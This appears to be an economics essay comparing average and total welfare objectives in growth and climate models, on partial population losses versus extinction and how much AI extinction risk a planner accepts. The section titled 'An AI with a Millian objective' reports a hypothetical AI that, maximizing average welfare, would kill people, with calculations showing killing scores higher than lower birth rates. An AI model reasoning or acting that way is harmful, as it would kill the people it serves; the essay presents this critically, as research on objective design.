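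Growiec and Prettner cite Grill when they define their Millian case, the average objective in their growth model, but their formula adds up the utility of the people alive at each date, an approach Grill rejects. He discusses an objection he calls Early Death, which is that if the planner averages welfare at each moment, the immediate death of anyone whose remaining life will be below average counts as an improvement. He avoids this by scoring whole lives and assigning each life to the year of its birth, so someone who dies young stays in the average and lowers it.

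He shows that averaging lifetime welfare is not enough, and that each life must be counted only in its year of birth. Suppose two people are born in the same year. One lives 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 90, and the other can live either 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50 or 70 years with a lifetime welfare of 48. If both lives count in every year they last, the yearly averages add up to 5,600 when the second person lives to 80 and to 5,730 when that person dies at 70. The early death raises the total because it removes a below-average life from the last ten averages. If each life counts only in its year of birth, the average is 70 with the longer life and 69 with the shorter one.

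Grill also limits his view to future people. He finds it implausible that helping someone alive today should be worth half as much if the population turns out to be twice as large as we thought, but he finds the same claim acceptable for people born in 2207. So the strongest defense of averaging does not support a model that applies it to the deaths of people already alive.

His version still has problems. Tarsney and colleagues describe three people, two born in the first period with a welfare of 21 and 31 and one born in the second with 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If everyone were worse off by 1 and the person at 21 were born in the second period instead, the averages would be 30 and 15, which add up to 45. The measure would improve even though everyone was worse off. This happens only when the timing of births changes, but a disaster or a large change in incomes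 could easily affect that.

Adding averages over time also brings back a form of the repugnant conclusion, as Hurka noticed in 1982. If a barely worthwhile life scores 1 and an excellent life scores 1,000, five million years of excellent lives score the same as five billion years of barely worthwhile ones. Grill is willing to accept this. A growth model largely avoids this conclusion by discounting, but it then gives almost no weight to either future beyond the first few centuries.

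### An AI with a Millian objective

Human planners would never act on most of these conclusions, because they have other reasons not to kill people. A very capable AI guided only by the welfare function would lack those reasons, so Growiec and Prettner warn that one maximizing average (Millian) welfare might resort to "outright killing". They expect one maximizing total welfare to aim instead for the largest possible population of people whose lives are barely worth living. They are describing a hypothetical AI powerful enough to control population size, not predicting what existing systems will do.

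The incentive to kill is especially strong in an automated economy, where the survivors' gain does not fade and each death raises average utility until only one person is left.

Discounting even favors killing people over lowering the birth rate. Suppose the AI is choosing how to halve the population of an automated economy, with γ = 2 and ρ = 3%. If half the people die at once, average utility rises immediately by 0.5, for a discounted gain of 16.7. If lower birth rates instead shrink the population by 2% a year, halving it takes about 35 years and the discounted gain is 11. The objective contains no penalty for the deaths themselves, so the faster method scores about 50% higher.

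Scoring existing people over their whole lives would add that penalty, but a preference for fewer births would remain. The Rawlsian objective, under which the AI considers only the worst-off person, has a similar flaw. If the minimum covers only the living, it rises when the worst-off person dies. An AI that could redistribute freely might share everything equally instead, but in an automated economy it could then raise the minimum further by reducing the number of people. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even an AI aligned with human welfare in principle could produce bad outcomes for many people, because its welfare function would differ from what some of them want.

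## How each objective compares a partial loss with extinction

Under the average objective, welfare in a fully automated economy rises with every death except the last. Suppose a catastrophe kills a share ψ of the population but leaves all capital intact, and the population never recovers. The table shows how welfare changes as ψ rises to 100%, with γ = 2 and a starting utility of 6. It covers two cases, one in which each survivor consumes as much as before and one in which the survivors share the unchanged output of an automated economy.

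| Share killed (ψ) | Average, same consumption | Average, automated economy | Total, same consumption | Total, automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | +0.2% | −1% | −0.8% |
| 10% | 0% | +1.7% | −10% | −8.5% |
| 50% | 0% | +8% | −50% | −46% |
| 90% | 0% | +15% | −90% | −88.5% |
| 99% | 0% | +16.5% | −99% | −98.8% |
| 100% | −100% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

As the share of the population killed rises, the change in total welfare falls steadily from zero to −100%. The change in average welfare stays at zero, or rises towards 17%, and then drops to −100% when the last person dies. With γ = 1, the gain has no upper limit. The last survivor of eight billion people would consume eight billion times as much as before, and average utility would reach 28.8, almost five times its starting level, before falling to zero at extinction.

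### The jump when the last person dies

The average utility of an empty population is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so modelers have to choose a value. Growiec and Prettner multiply utility at each date by the probability that humanity is still alive, which scores an empty world at zero. The size of the drop depends on this convention, and a modeler who scored an empty world at 6 would find no drop.

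If extinction is given the usual score of zero, a planner who uses the average objective would accept the certain death of 99% of people to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, provided that the survivors consume as before. The deaths leave average welfare unchanged, while the risk of extinction lowers expected future welfare by a millionth.

The general form, which raises population to a power ν, replaces the jump with a steep slope. If 99% of people die and the survivors consume as before, 10% of welfare remains at ν = 0.5 and 63% at ν = 0.1. At ν = 0.1, the deaths of the last 1% of people therefore reduce welfare more than the deaths of the first 99%.

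### When the population recovers

The steady fall in total welfare depends on the assumption that the surviving population grows at the old rate and never catches up. If survivors have larger families, the population catches up and the loss is smaller.

Suppose the population would have stayed constant without the catastrophe, and the gap shrinks at a rate r a year. After t years, the missing share of the population is ψe^(−rt). If everyone's utility stays the same, the loss as a share of all future welfare is

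∫ ψ e^(−(ρ+r)t) dt ÷ ∫ e^(−ρt) dt = ψρ/(ρ + r)

If the population would have grown at a steady rate n, ρ − n replaces ρ. With r = 0, the loss is ψ, as in the table above. The next table gives the loss when half the population dies.

| Speed of recovery (r) | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5% a year | 43% | 33% | 8% |
| 1% a year | 37.5% | 25% | 4.5% |
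| 2% a year | 30% | 17% | 2.4% |

A planner who discounts very little and expects a recovery therefore treats the death of half of humanity as a small fraction of the loss from extinction, even under the total objective. The fraction is small because lowering the discount rate increases the loss from extinction much more than it increases the partial loss. With ρ and r both at 1%, the death of half the population is equivalent to losing 25 years of the whole world's welfare at its present level, and extinction is equivalent to losing 100 years. With ρ at 0.1%, the figures are 45 years and 1,000 years.

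Nothing in the growth models guarantees that the population recovers. After the Black Death, recurring plague prevented recovery in much of Europe for a century, and survivors of a future catastrophe might not want larger families than people have now.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows how far births offset ordinary deaths. It gives each person a yearly chance m of dying, humanity a yearly chance M of extinction, and the population a birth rate b, and it leaves out every other reason for discounting. A selfish person then discounts the future at roughly m + M, because either kind of death ends their consumption. If m is 1% and M is 0.1%, that rate is 1.1% a year. A planner who uses the total objective discounts at M + m − b, which is 0.1% if births match deaths. A planner who uses the average objective discounts at M, whatever the values of m and b.

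Births replace the people who die in an ordinary year, but they don't make up for a sudden loss. If birth and death rates stay the same, a population cut in half remains half as large as it would have been. To close the gap, survivors must have more children than people did before, or live longer.

The yearly risk of extinction also changes how a partial loss compares with extinction, because it acts like extra discounting. For the planner with ρ at 0.1% and recovery at 1% a year, the death of half the population removes 4.5% of the future's value. If humanity also faces a 1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the effective discount rate rises to 1.1% and the same deaths remove 26%. The planner expects a much shorter future, so the recovery years make up more of it.

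Growiec and Prettner also conclude from this effect that people who come to believe extinction is likely become less patient, and so less willing to spend money on preventing it. The exception is spending they believe will lower the risk itself, because success would also make them more patient.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. The survivors of the first war could still have almost all of human history ahead of them, because the Earth will stay habitable for around a billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old.

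The recovery formula doesn't suit a loss this large, because closing 1% of a 99% gap in the first year would almost double the population in that year. It is more realistic to assume that the population grows by 1% a year until it reaches its old level, which takes about 460 years. The table divides the loss of the whole future between Parfit's two steps, again with everyone's utility unchanged.

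| Objective and discount rate | From peace to 99% killed | From 99% killed to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Average, any rate | 0% | 100% |
| Total, no recovery, any rate | 99% | 1% |
| Total, recovery, ρ = 3% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Total, recovery, ρ = 1% | 94% | 6% |
| Total, recovery, ρ = 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Total, recovery, ρ = 0.1% | 30% | 70% |
| Total, recovery, ρ = 0.01% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

Parfit argued that the difference between losing 99% of the population and extinction is greater than the difference between no loss and losing 99%. The total objective implies this only if the discount rate is below about 0.2% a year when the survivors' numbers grow by 1% a year, or about 0.4% when they grow by 2%. Most growth models use discount rates well above both figures, so under the total objective they imply the majority view that Parfit was arguing against, that losing the first 99% is the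 greater loss.

Parfit's conclusion also requires the planner to count people who are not yet born. For someone who cares only about people already alive, 99% of the loss occurs when the first 99% of people die and 1% when the rest die. Parfit noted that someone who doesn't care about the sum of happiness could still agree with him because they value science, art and moral progress, which a small group of survivors could carry on but extinction would end.

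The average objective also makes the step from 99% killed to extinction the greater loss, but it does so by counting the deaths of the 99% as no loss. Parfit assumed that a war killing 99% of people would be much worse than peace. A real nuclear war would also destroy cities and factories, so the survivors would probably be poorer and average welfare would fall, but entirely because of their poverty.

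A war that killed 99% of people might also leave the survivors less able to withstand a later disaster. Suppose it gave them a one-in-five chance of dying out soon afterwards. With ρ at 0.1%, the expected loss under the total objective would rise from 30% to 44% of the future. Under the average objective it would rise from zero to 20%. A partial loss that makes extinction more likely is therefore serious under both objectives, and deaths by themselves can reduce average welfare only by raising this risk.

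### A tenth of the people or a tenth of a chance

Jones notes at the end of his paper that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population in each period as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction, because an individual has a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two risks should not be treated alike, and that a planner who respected this feeling might accept less extinction risk.

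The total objective adds up expected welfare, so when each survivor's consumption is the same, it depends only on the expected number of survivors. If 10% of people die in each of ten periods, about 35% of the population is still alive at the end. If humanity instead faces a 10% chance of extinction in each period, there is about a 35% chance that everyone is alive at the end and a 65% chance that nobody is. The expected number of survivors is the same in both cases, so the total objective values them equally.

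Under total welfare, equating the death of 10% of people with a 10% chance of extinction also requires that the population never recovers. In Jones's model with birth and death rates, the effective discount rate is 2%. If a catastrophe killed 10% of people once and the population gap then closed at 1% a year, the loss would equal that from a 6.7% chance of extinction. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the equivalent chance would be less than 1%.

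Under the average objective, a 10% chance of extinction lowers expected future welfare by 10%, while the death of 10% of people does not lower it at all. The feeling Jones describes, that extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths, is therefore consistent with both the average objective and a patient version of the total objective, so it does not show which is right.

Jones's argument from the individual's standpoint also assumes that people care only about their own survival. Growiec and Prettner note that "we had better not all die on the same day", because parents who die can leave children behind. A person who cares about their family or community has reason to fear extinction more than an equal chance of dying alone.

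### Disliking many deaths at once

A planner can also separate the two risks without any appeal to recovery, by disliking uncertainty about total welfare itself. Let W be the total welfare of the whole future, with W = 1 if nothing goes wrong. Instead of the expected value of W, the planner maximizes the expected value of

(1 − e^(−kW))/k

where k measures aversion to risk. As k approaches zero, the formula becomes W and the planner is neutral, as in Jones's model. When k is larger, each additional unit of welfare adds less, so a chance of losing everything weighs more heavily than a certain loss of the same expected size.

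If the population never recovers and survivors consume as before, killing 10% of people leaves W = 0.9 for certain. A 10% chance of extinction leaves W = 1 with 90% probability and W = 0 otherwise. The table shows what share of people would have to die for certain for the planner to consider it as bad as a 10% chance of extinction.

| Aversion to risk (k) | Certain deaths as bad as a 10% chance of extinction |
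|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 55% |

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, use this function for a related problem, in which the date of civilization's collapse is uncertain. They compare it with the standard model, which adds up discounted utility until the collapse. The standard planner is neutral about risk to this sum, so a collapse that might come very early or very late is no worse than one on a known date that yields the same expected sum.

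The alternative planner does not discount utility merely because it comes later. The planner still prefers some consumption sooner, because a collapse cannot take away welfare that people have already enjoyed. When the risk of collapse is fixed, both models can therefore produce the same interest rate and nearly the same saving, so it is hard to tell from data on saving and interest rates which one describes society's preferences.

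The two models give different results when the planner can reduce the risk. If consumption and the yearly chance of collapse h stay constant, the alternative planner would pay 1 + ρ/h times as much as the standard planner for a small reduction in risk. With ρ at 1.5% and h at 0.01%, that is 151 times as much. The difference arises because only the standard planner discounts the future that a collapse would destroy.

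Bommier and colleagues measure the effect in a simplified climate model, where greenhouse gases raise the chance of a collapse that cuts consumption by 85% from its initial level. Switching from the standard planner to the alternative one changes the recommended policy about as much as multiplying the pollution-related risk by 100. When they lower the standard planner's discount rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, the two planners recommend almost the same policy. The collapse in their model lowers consumption but does not reduce the population, so the results do not measure how a planner would rank partial losses against extinction.

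The same attitude applied to deaths is called catastrophe avoidance. In the 1980s, the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Peter Fishburn defined it as preferring a known number of deaths to a gamble with the same expected number. Bommier and colleagues report that economists disagree about whether a society should have this preference.

Marc Fleurbaey argues for the opposite, because a planner may dislike unequal outcomes. If exactly 10 people out of 100 die, those 10 lose everything and the other 90 lose nothing. If there is a 10% chance that all 100 die, everyone shares the same fate. A planner who cares enough about equality would choose the gamble. This reasoning is harder to accept when the group is all of humanity and nobody would be left to benefit from the equality.

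Catastrophe avoidance also conflicts with what individuals would choose for themselves. With k = 2, the planner would accept the certain death of up to 25% of people to avoid a 10% chance of extinction. Each person's chance of dying would rise from 10% to 25%, so anyone who cared only about their own survival would object. Defending the planner's choice requires a reason to value humanity's survival beyond the interests of people now alive, such as the interests of later generations.

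### Shared risk and individual risk in evolution

One explanation of why people fear shared disasters more than individual ones comes from evolutionary biology. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, present an earlier argument of Robson's. In its simplest version, each individual reproduces without a partner, has some number of offspring, and then dies.

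Suppose each individual has a 90% chance of having two offspring and a 10% chance of having none. If these outcomes are independent, the population grows by a factor of 1.8 each generation. If everyone shares the same outcome, the population has a 90% chance of doubling each generation and a 10% chance of dying out. The expected population is the same in both cases, which is Jones's equivalence again. But after 50 generations, the population with shared risk has only a 0.5% chance of still existing. Natural selection therefore favors individuals who avoid the shared risk.

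The argument also applies when there is no risk of extinction. Suppose individuals have one or three offspring with equal probability. If their luck is independent, the population doubles each generation, growing by a factor of 1,024 over ten generations. If they all have the same luck in each generation, five good generations and five bad ones multiply the population by only 243, or about 1.73 per generation.

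Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes challenged this conclusion by describing the risk in terms of growth rates. Steady growth at the average of the two rates in the example also multiplies the population by 1.73 per generation, so the shared risk does not slow growth relative to that steady path. Robson and Samuelson reply that both results are correct but compare the risky path with different steady paths. When they add age differences to the model, shared risk to birth rates slows growth at older ages and speeds it up at younger ones, while rare shared swings in death rates speed up growth at every age.

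That last result, which seems to favor shared risk of death, concerns death rates that vary over time, whereas a catastrophe cuts the population all at once. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), where Robatto and Szentes made their challenge, treats such disasters separately and finds that evolution favors less tolerance of them than of individual risks. This finding is more relevant to a partial loss.

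Evolution can explain the instinct Jones mentions, but it doesn't show that a planner should follow it, because natural selection favors whatever makes a lineage grow, which need not be good for anyone in it. Growiec and Prettner suggest that if society dreads extinction more than its probability warrants, modelers can represent the extra dread with a higher discount rate. But a higher rate makes the far future count for less, and in their calculations, a planner with a higher rate accepts an AI that would cause extinction sooner.

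## What the same choice did to climate policy models

Climate economists have run their models with both average and total welfare as the objective. Their results are the best available measure of how much the choice can change a policy recommendation. In these models, output causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys part of later output. The planner decides how much to spend on cutting emissions now to prevent damage later. Economists usually report the answer as a carbon price. In the planner's best plan, this price equals the social cost of carbon, which is the harm that one more ton of carbon dioxide does over time, measured in today's dollars.

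Millner points out that DICE, a widely used model by the economist William Nordhaus, maximizes total welfare. So do all the other leading models of this type. Climate economists have argued for years about how heavily to discount the future, but few have questioned the weight on population.

### One model, two objectives

Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, ran the 2013 version of DICE under both the total and the average objective. They kept Nordhaus's discount rate of 1.5% and curvature of 1.45, and fixed saving at 25.8% of output. For each objective they tried the United Nations' low, medium and high population projections. In the low and high projections, women have half a child fewer and half a child more, respectively, than in the medium one. After 2100 they tapered the population growth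 rate to zero by 2195.

| Result | Total objective | Average objective |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the 2025 carbon price, low to high population | 85% | 5% |
| Welfare on the high path (medium = 100) | 192.3 | 99.5 |
| Welfare on the low path (medium = 100) | 40.4 | 100.6 |

A larger population raises the carbon price because more people produce more emissions and more people suffer from any given amount of warming. The average objective leaves out the second effect, so its price barely changes with population in 2025. Its prices for the high and low population paths diverge only decades later, when the extra emissions have built up. Under the total objective, the price gap between these paths grows to 120% by 2050. The optimal peak temperature is lower when the population is larger, especially under the total objective, because the planner stops emissions sooner.

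When a climate policy model maximizes total welfare, population growth offsets the discount rate ρ, as it does in growth models. The high and low population paths differ about as much as two constant growth rates 1.4 percentage points apart. Switching between them changes the best policy about as much as raising ρ from 0.1% to 1.5%, which covers most of the range climate economists argue about.

The last two rows of the table compare whole futures instead of policies. Under the total objective, the low-population future is worth less than half as much as the medium one. Under the average objective it is slightly better, since each person has more capital and suffers less climate damage. Scovronick and colleagues conclude that this is awkward for their own field, because many researchers recommend slower population growth as a climate policy. Standard models use the total objective, and would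 support that advice only if the planner used something like the average one.

The cost of meeting a temperature target also depends on whether the planner maximizes total or average welfare. If the world must stay below 2 °C, moving from the medium to the low population path saves tens of billions of dollars a year in the near term when the planner maximizes total welfare. That is enough to pay for some of the education and family planning programs that would lower birth rates. When the planner maximizes average welfare, almost all of the savings come much later. Emissions pressure is the same in both cases, so the near-term difference comes entirely from the choice of objective.

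In their supplement, Scovronick and colleagues describe another average, which divides everyone's discounted utility by the discounted number of people, present and future. In DICE it gives the same carbon prices as the total objective, because no policy in the model changes the number of people, so the divisor is always the same. The small response in the table comes from averaging at each date, as growth models do. But if half the population died at the start and the survivors consumed as before, neither average would change.

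In *How population growth relates to climate change*, a commentary on the study, the demographer Lutz calls the result important but distrusts the models behind it because they equate income with wellbeing. They also value lives lost to climate change in dollars, according to national income, so an American life counts for many times more than an African one. Finally, they treat people as passive victims, although educated people adapt better to a changing climate and choose to have fewer children.

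Lutz therefore argues that population size and living standards are linked. He compares a scenario in which schooling expands rapidly and world population peaks at 8.5 billion around mid-century with one in which schooling stalls and population reaches almost 13 billion by 2100. He prefers the first under both average and total welfare, because he expects the gap in average wellbeing to be larger than the gap in population.

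He gives no figures for wellbeing, but his claim requires average utility in the smaller world to be at least 1.5 times as high as in the larger one. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, that is impossible if people in the larger world already consume as much as Americans do, because their utility is 6 and the maximum is 7. If they consume $10,000 a year, people in the smaller world would need to consume about $16,600, which is a plausible gap between a badly educated world and a well-educated one.

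### Weitzman's catastrophe

Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that a small chance of climate catastrophe could outweigh everything else in the calculation, including the discount rate. His "dismal theorem" assumes that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse, and that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, society's willingness to give up present consumption for a guaranteed extra unit in the future can be infinite.

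His welfare function adds today's utility to the expected utility of future consumption and leaves out population. Millner considers it absurd to imagine consumption falling towards zero while the number of people stays the same. He thinks the function can be read as accounting for population only if it averages utility over whoever is alive.

Weighting utility by population can reduce the welfare loss from a catastrophe. With γ = 2 and no constant, utility is −1/c. Set present consumption and population to 1. If consumption falls to a hundredth of its present level, average utility falls from −1 to −100. But if population also falls to a hundredth, total utility stays at −1. Millner shows more generally that expected welfare stays finite if population falls fast enough as consumption does. How fast depends on the curvature of utility, and at γ = 2 population must fall more than proportionally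 to consumption.

Millner makes this point with the critical-level function he prefers, and he attributes the smaller weight on catastrophes to counting people properly. But part of the reduction arises only because starving people have negative utility, so their deaths count as gains.

Compared with total welfare, average welfare exaggerates the disaster in Weitzman's case because the survivors are destitute. When a catastrophe kills part of the population but spares capital, the survivors may be rich, so average welfare can hide the disaster.

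### Adding a risk of extinction

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, let climate policy affect whether humanity survives. Their model gives humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and each degree of warming above 1 °C adds a further yearly chance b. They compare three emission paths: no new policy, a limit of 3 °C and a limit of 2 °C. They score each with

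W = expected value of N(ever)^(β−1) × Σ n(t) × [u(c(t)) − u(c̄)]

n(t) is the size of each generation, N(ever) is the number of people who live between the model's first year and extinction, and c̄ is a consumption threshold. The formula gives total utility above the threshold when β = 1 and the average over everyone who lives in that period when β = 0.

This average differs from the average objective in growth models, under which extinction removes all future welfare. Extinction lowers the average here only because later generations are richer. If every generation lived equally well, extinction would reduce the number of people but leave their average welfare unchanged.

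The preferred policy depends mostly on the extinction risk. With the total objective and γ = 2, even an added extinction risk of one in ten million a year per degree of warming makes the 3 °C path better than no policy, before the planner counts any economic damage from warming. Adding the damage changes the preferred policy only if warming carries no extinction risk at all. One reason is that the planner discounts the future only for the chance that it won't happen, so a tiny change in that chance affects an enormous number of people. The horizon has to be at least 10,000 years, because a shorter one can cut off so much of the benefit that doing nothing looks better.

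The weight on population (β) matters only when the added risk of extinction is very small. With γ = 1.5 and an added risk of one in a million a year per degree, the average planner chooses 3 °C and the total planner chooses 2 °C. At one in 100,000 or more, every value of β leads to 2 °C. Over a century, a yearly risk of one in 100,000 adds up to a 0.1% chance of extinction per degree. The disagreement is wider with γ = 3. At one in a million, the average planner prefers no policy, while the total planner still chooses 2 °C.

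Méjean and colleagues concede that there is little or no empirical basis for the baseline extinction risk, and they try values of b that differ by a factor of 100,000. Their finding that the objectives agree at higher risks therefore depends on the assumed risk, and it applies only to extinction.

### When the choice might not matter

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, doubt that policymakers need to settle these questions first. They are responding to the worry, which they associate with the philosopher John Broome, that if we don't know how to value population, we don't know what to do. Budolfson and Spears also worked on the DICE study, so they know how large the differences can be.

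The first of their two replies is that rival theories may rank the available policies differently and still agree on the best one. Suppose every extra cut in emissions improves both objectives. The total planner may think 90% decarbonization much worse than 100%, and the average planner may think it only slightly worse, but both choose 100%. Economists call this a corner solution because the best choice lies at the limit of what is possible.

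Their more realistic example is investment in the education and health of young women in poor countries, which improves lives and leads some women to have fewer children. If it also reduces climate risk enough that more people live in later centuries than otherwise would, both average and total welfare rise.

The second reply is that the repugnant conclusion requires populations of unlimited size, which no real policy will ever involve. A planner can use the total objective for populations up to some huge limit and leave open how to rank larger ones. Arrhenius and colleagues prove that such a rule can satisfy limited versions of the principles that otherwise conflict. They admit that a similar paradox may return within the limit, because a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives can still outrank billions of excellent ones. This reply also helps only people who already favor the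 total objective.

The first reply works only if some climate policy is best under every theory, and Arrhenius and colleagues accept that there may be no such policy. They also point out that a politician who must trade climate policy against health care needs to know how much worse 95% is than 100%, which agreement about the best option doesn't settle. In the DICE results, the average and total objectives disagree. Without a risk of extinction in the model, the low-population future is worth 40.4% of the medium one under the total objective, so some further benefit would have to multiply its value by about 2.5 for the two objectives to agree.

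For a partial loss, the first reply works if the survivors become poorer, as they probably would after a nuclear war. If they become richer, neither reply helps.

### What happens to population in these models

None of these climate models allows a policy or a disaster to kill part of the population, so their results are not a direct precedent.

| Model | What happens to population |
|---|---|
| DICE, in Scovronick and colleagues | Follows a path set in advance |
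| Weitzman's two-period model | Does not appear |
| Bommier and colleagues' climate model | Stays the same when a collapse cuts consumption |
| Méjean and colleagues' model | Follows a path set in advance until extinction, then falls to zero |
| Millner's proposed formula | Falls as consumption falls, but he does not simulate it |

Méjean and colleagues describe their treatment of population as "all or nothing" and name partial extinction as a subject for later work. Millner's formula comes closest to covering partial extinction, since it lets population fall partway. But in his formula population falls when people become poor, whereas a catastrophe that kills part of the population and spares capital leaves survivors with more capital each.

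The low-population comparison in DICE includes a future with fewer, slightly richer people. But that population shrinks over two centuries through lower birth rates, and the researchers chose that path rather than letting warming or policy cause it.

DICE also does not subtract deaths caused by climate change from its population. Its damage estimates include deaths from disease, but only as a percentage loss of output. A death therefore makes the average person in the model poorer, which lowers even average welfare. If the model instead removed the person and left output unchanged, average welfare would not fall.

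DICE sets the zero point of utility at an income of $3,775 a year. Scovronick and colleagues note that any other figure would give the same carbon prices, but only because population is fixed in advance. If the figure is treated as consumption, its effect when population falls can be calculated for a fully automated economy where everyone consumes $10,000 a year. If half of them die and the rest consume $20,000, DICE's utility function gives a 49% gain in average welfare and a 26% loss in total welfare. This total loss is smaller than the 46% in Jones's calibration with γ = 2 because, at $10,000, DICE's function makes a year of life worth only about 1.2 years of consumption.

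## What the choice does to the verdicts of AI growth models

In the main growth models of AI, as in the climate models, a catastrophe kills everyone or nobody. This limitation matters more for the AI models because economists built them to weigh growth against deaths, and some of the dangers they list, such as an engineered virus, could easily leave survivors.

### How much extinction risk Jones's planner accepts

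In the richer of Jones's two models, people are born at a yearly rate b and die at a yearly rate m. The planner uses the total objective and decides once whether to adopt an AI. Adoption raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, but there is a chance δ that every human dies at the moment of adoption. The extinction cutoff δ* is the highest δ at which the planner still adopts the AI.

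Let r be the effective discount rate, which here is ρ − b + m and equals 2% in Jones's baseline. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to one, welfare per starting person is

W(g) = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

The first term is welfare if people lived at the utility ceiling forever. The second is their shortfall from that ceiling, which shrinks when growth is faster. Without the AI, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With it, welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The planner adopts the AI if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so δ must be below 4.9%. Faster growth removes two thirds of the shortfall, but the shortfall without the AI is only 7% of the ceiling, so the AI adds little to welfare.

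| Curvature | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, infinite consumption at once | Cutoff, 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle column shows Jones's extreme case, in which AI delivers infinite consumption on the day it is adopted. With γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return. Jones calls this result "unappealing" and treats it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ. He published the model in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights*, but the figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

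The starting population cancels, as in Jones's simpler model, so an average planner with the same effective discount rate would reach the same cutoffs in the first two columns. The two planners have the same rate if births match deaths, because r then equals ρ. If the AI kills everyone or nobody and doesn't change ordinary mortality, the choice of objective makes no difference.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

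Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop the AI and asks what it should pay to make it safer. This time he has a representative person maximize their own expected utility, rather than total or average welfare, and in the baseline that person places no value on later generations. Spending lowers a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away.

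The argument starts from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People responded by cutting economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP. Experts estimate that the risk from AI is at least as high, so similar spending might make sense. At $10 million for a statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

Jones gives an approximation for the share of GDP to spend each year:

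share ≈ φ × δ₀ × V − 1/(ξT)

δ₀ is the extinction risk with no spending, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. V is the value of the person's remaining life, in years of consumption. T is the number of years before the risk arrives, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, T is 10 and V is about 120, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40% of GDP. The approximation fails for shares this large, and the exact answer is 15.8%, or 8.3% if δ₀ is 0.5%. Across simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the average share is above 8%.

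A person maximizing their own utility cares about their chance of dying, whether or not others die too, so the same equations can handle a partial loss. Suppose the chance of extinction is only 0.1%, but there is also a 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population. Each person's risk of death is 0.1% + 0.9% = 1%, so if spending works equally well against both dangers, the optimal amount is again 15.8% of GDP. A planner who averages over survivors counts only the 0.1% chance of extinction. The first term of the formula falls to 0.06 while the second stays at 0.2, so the planner spends nothing. The exact equation also gives zero spending.

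### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Growiec and Prettner find a lower limit on acceptable risk. In their baseline, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and an AI that takes over decision-making raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner adopts it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but this is a mistake, since the table has 0.0028 as a fraction.) If the immediate risk is 0.003% and the AI might also turn lethal after 50 years, the planner adopts it only if the chance of the later disaster is below 1.2%. If the yearly extinction risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never adopts the AI.

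They also calculate how much consumption the planner would sacrifice for safety. With γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even for risks of 1% at takeover and 1% fifty years later, which they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate, the planner would give up at least 10%.

In their notation, C is total consumption, but their calculations appear to use consumption per person. Their cutoffs for γ = 1, 1.5 and 2 are all correct if today's consumption is about 47,000. That is a plausible figure in dollars for one person in a rich country, while the whole world consumes tens of trillions. The calculations therefore measure the welfare of an average person.

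The figure of 47,000 also helps explain why their limit is so much stricter than Jones's. Their utility function is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero when C is 1. If C is measured in dollars, this means life is worth living on anything above a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If the constant in their function is changed so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the tolerated risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that society should accept almost no risk therefore depends heavily on the consumption level at which utility is zero.

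Growiec and Prettner say their results can be read as total welfare only if adopting the AI does not affect population growth. A catastrophe that kills part of the population violates this condition.

With the baseline parameters, the cutoff for accepting the AI is an expected loss of 0.28%. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that half of humanity dies. The total planner counts an expected loss of 0.1% + 0.5% = 0.6% and rejects the AI. The average planner counts only the 0.1% chance of extinction and accepts it.

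The two planners differ even more in their willingness to pay. A 20% chance that half of humanity dies has the same expected death toll as a 10% chance of extinction. If γ = 1 and survivors consume as before, the total planner would therefore pay the same 87.5% of consumption to avoid it, while the average planner would pay nothing. If the survivors instead inherit the capital of a fully automated economy and consume twice as much, the average planner would give up 13% of consumption every year to keep the risk.

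### Growing faster to escape danger

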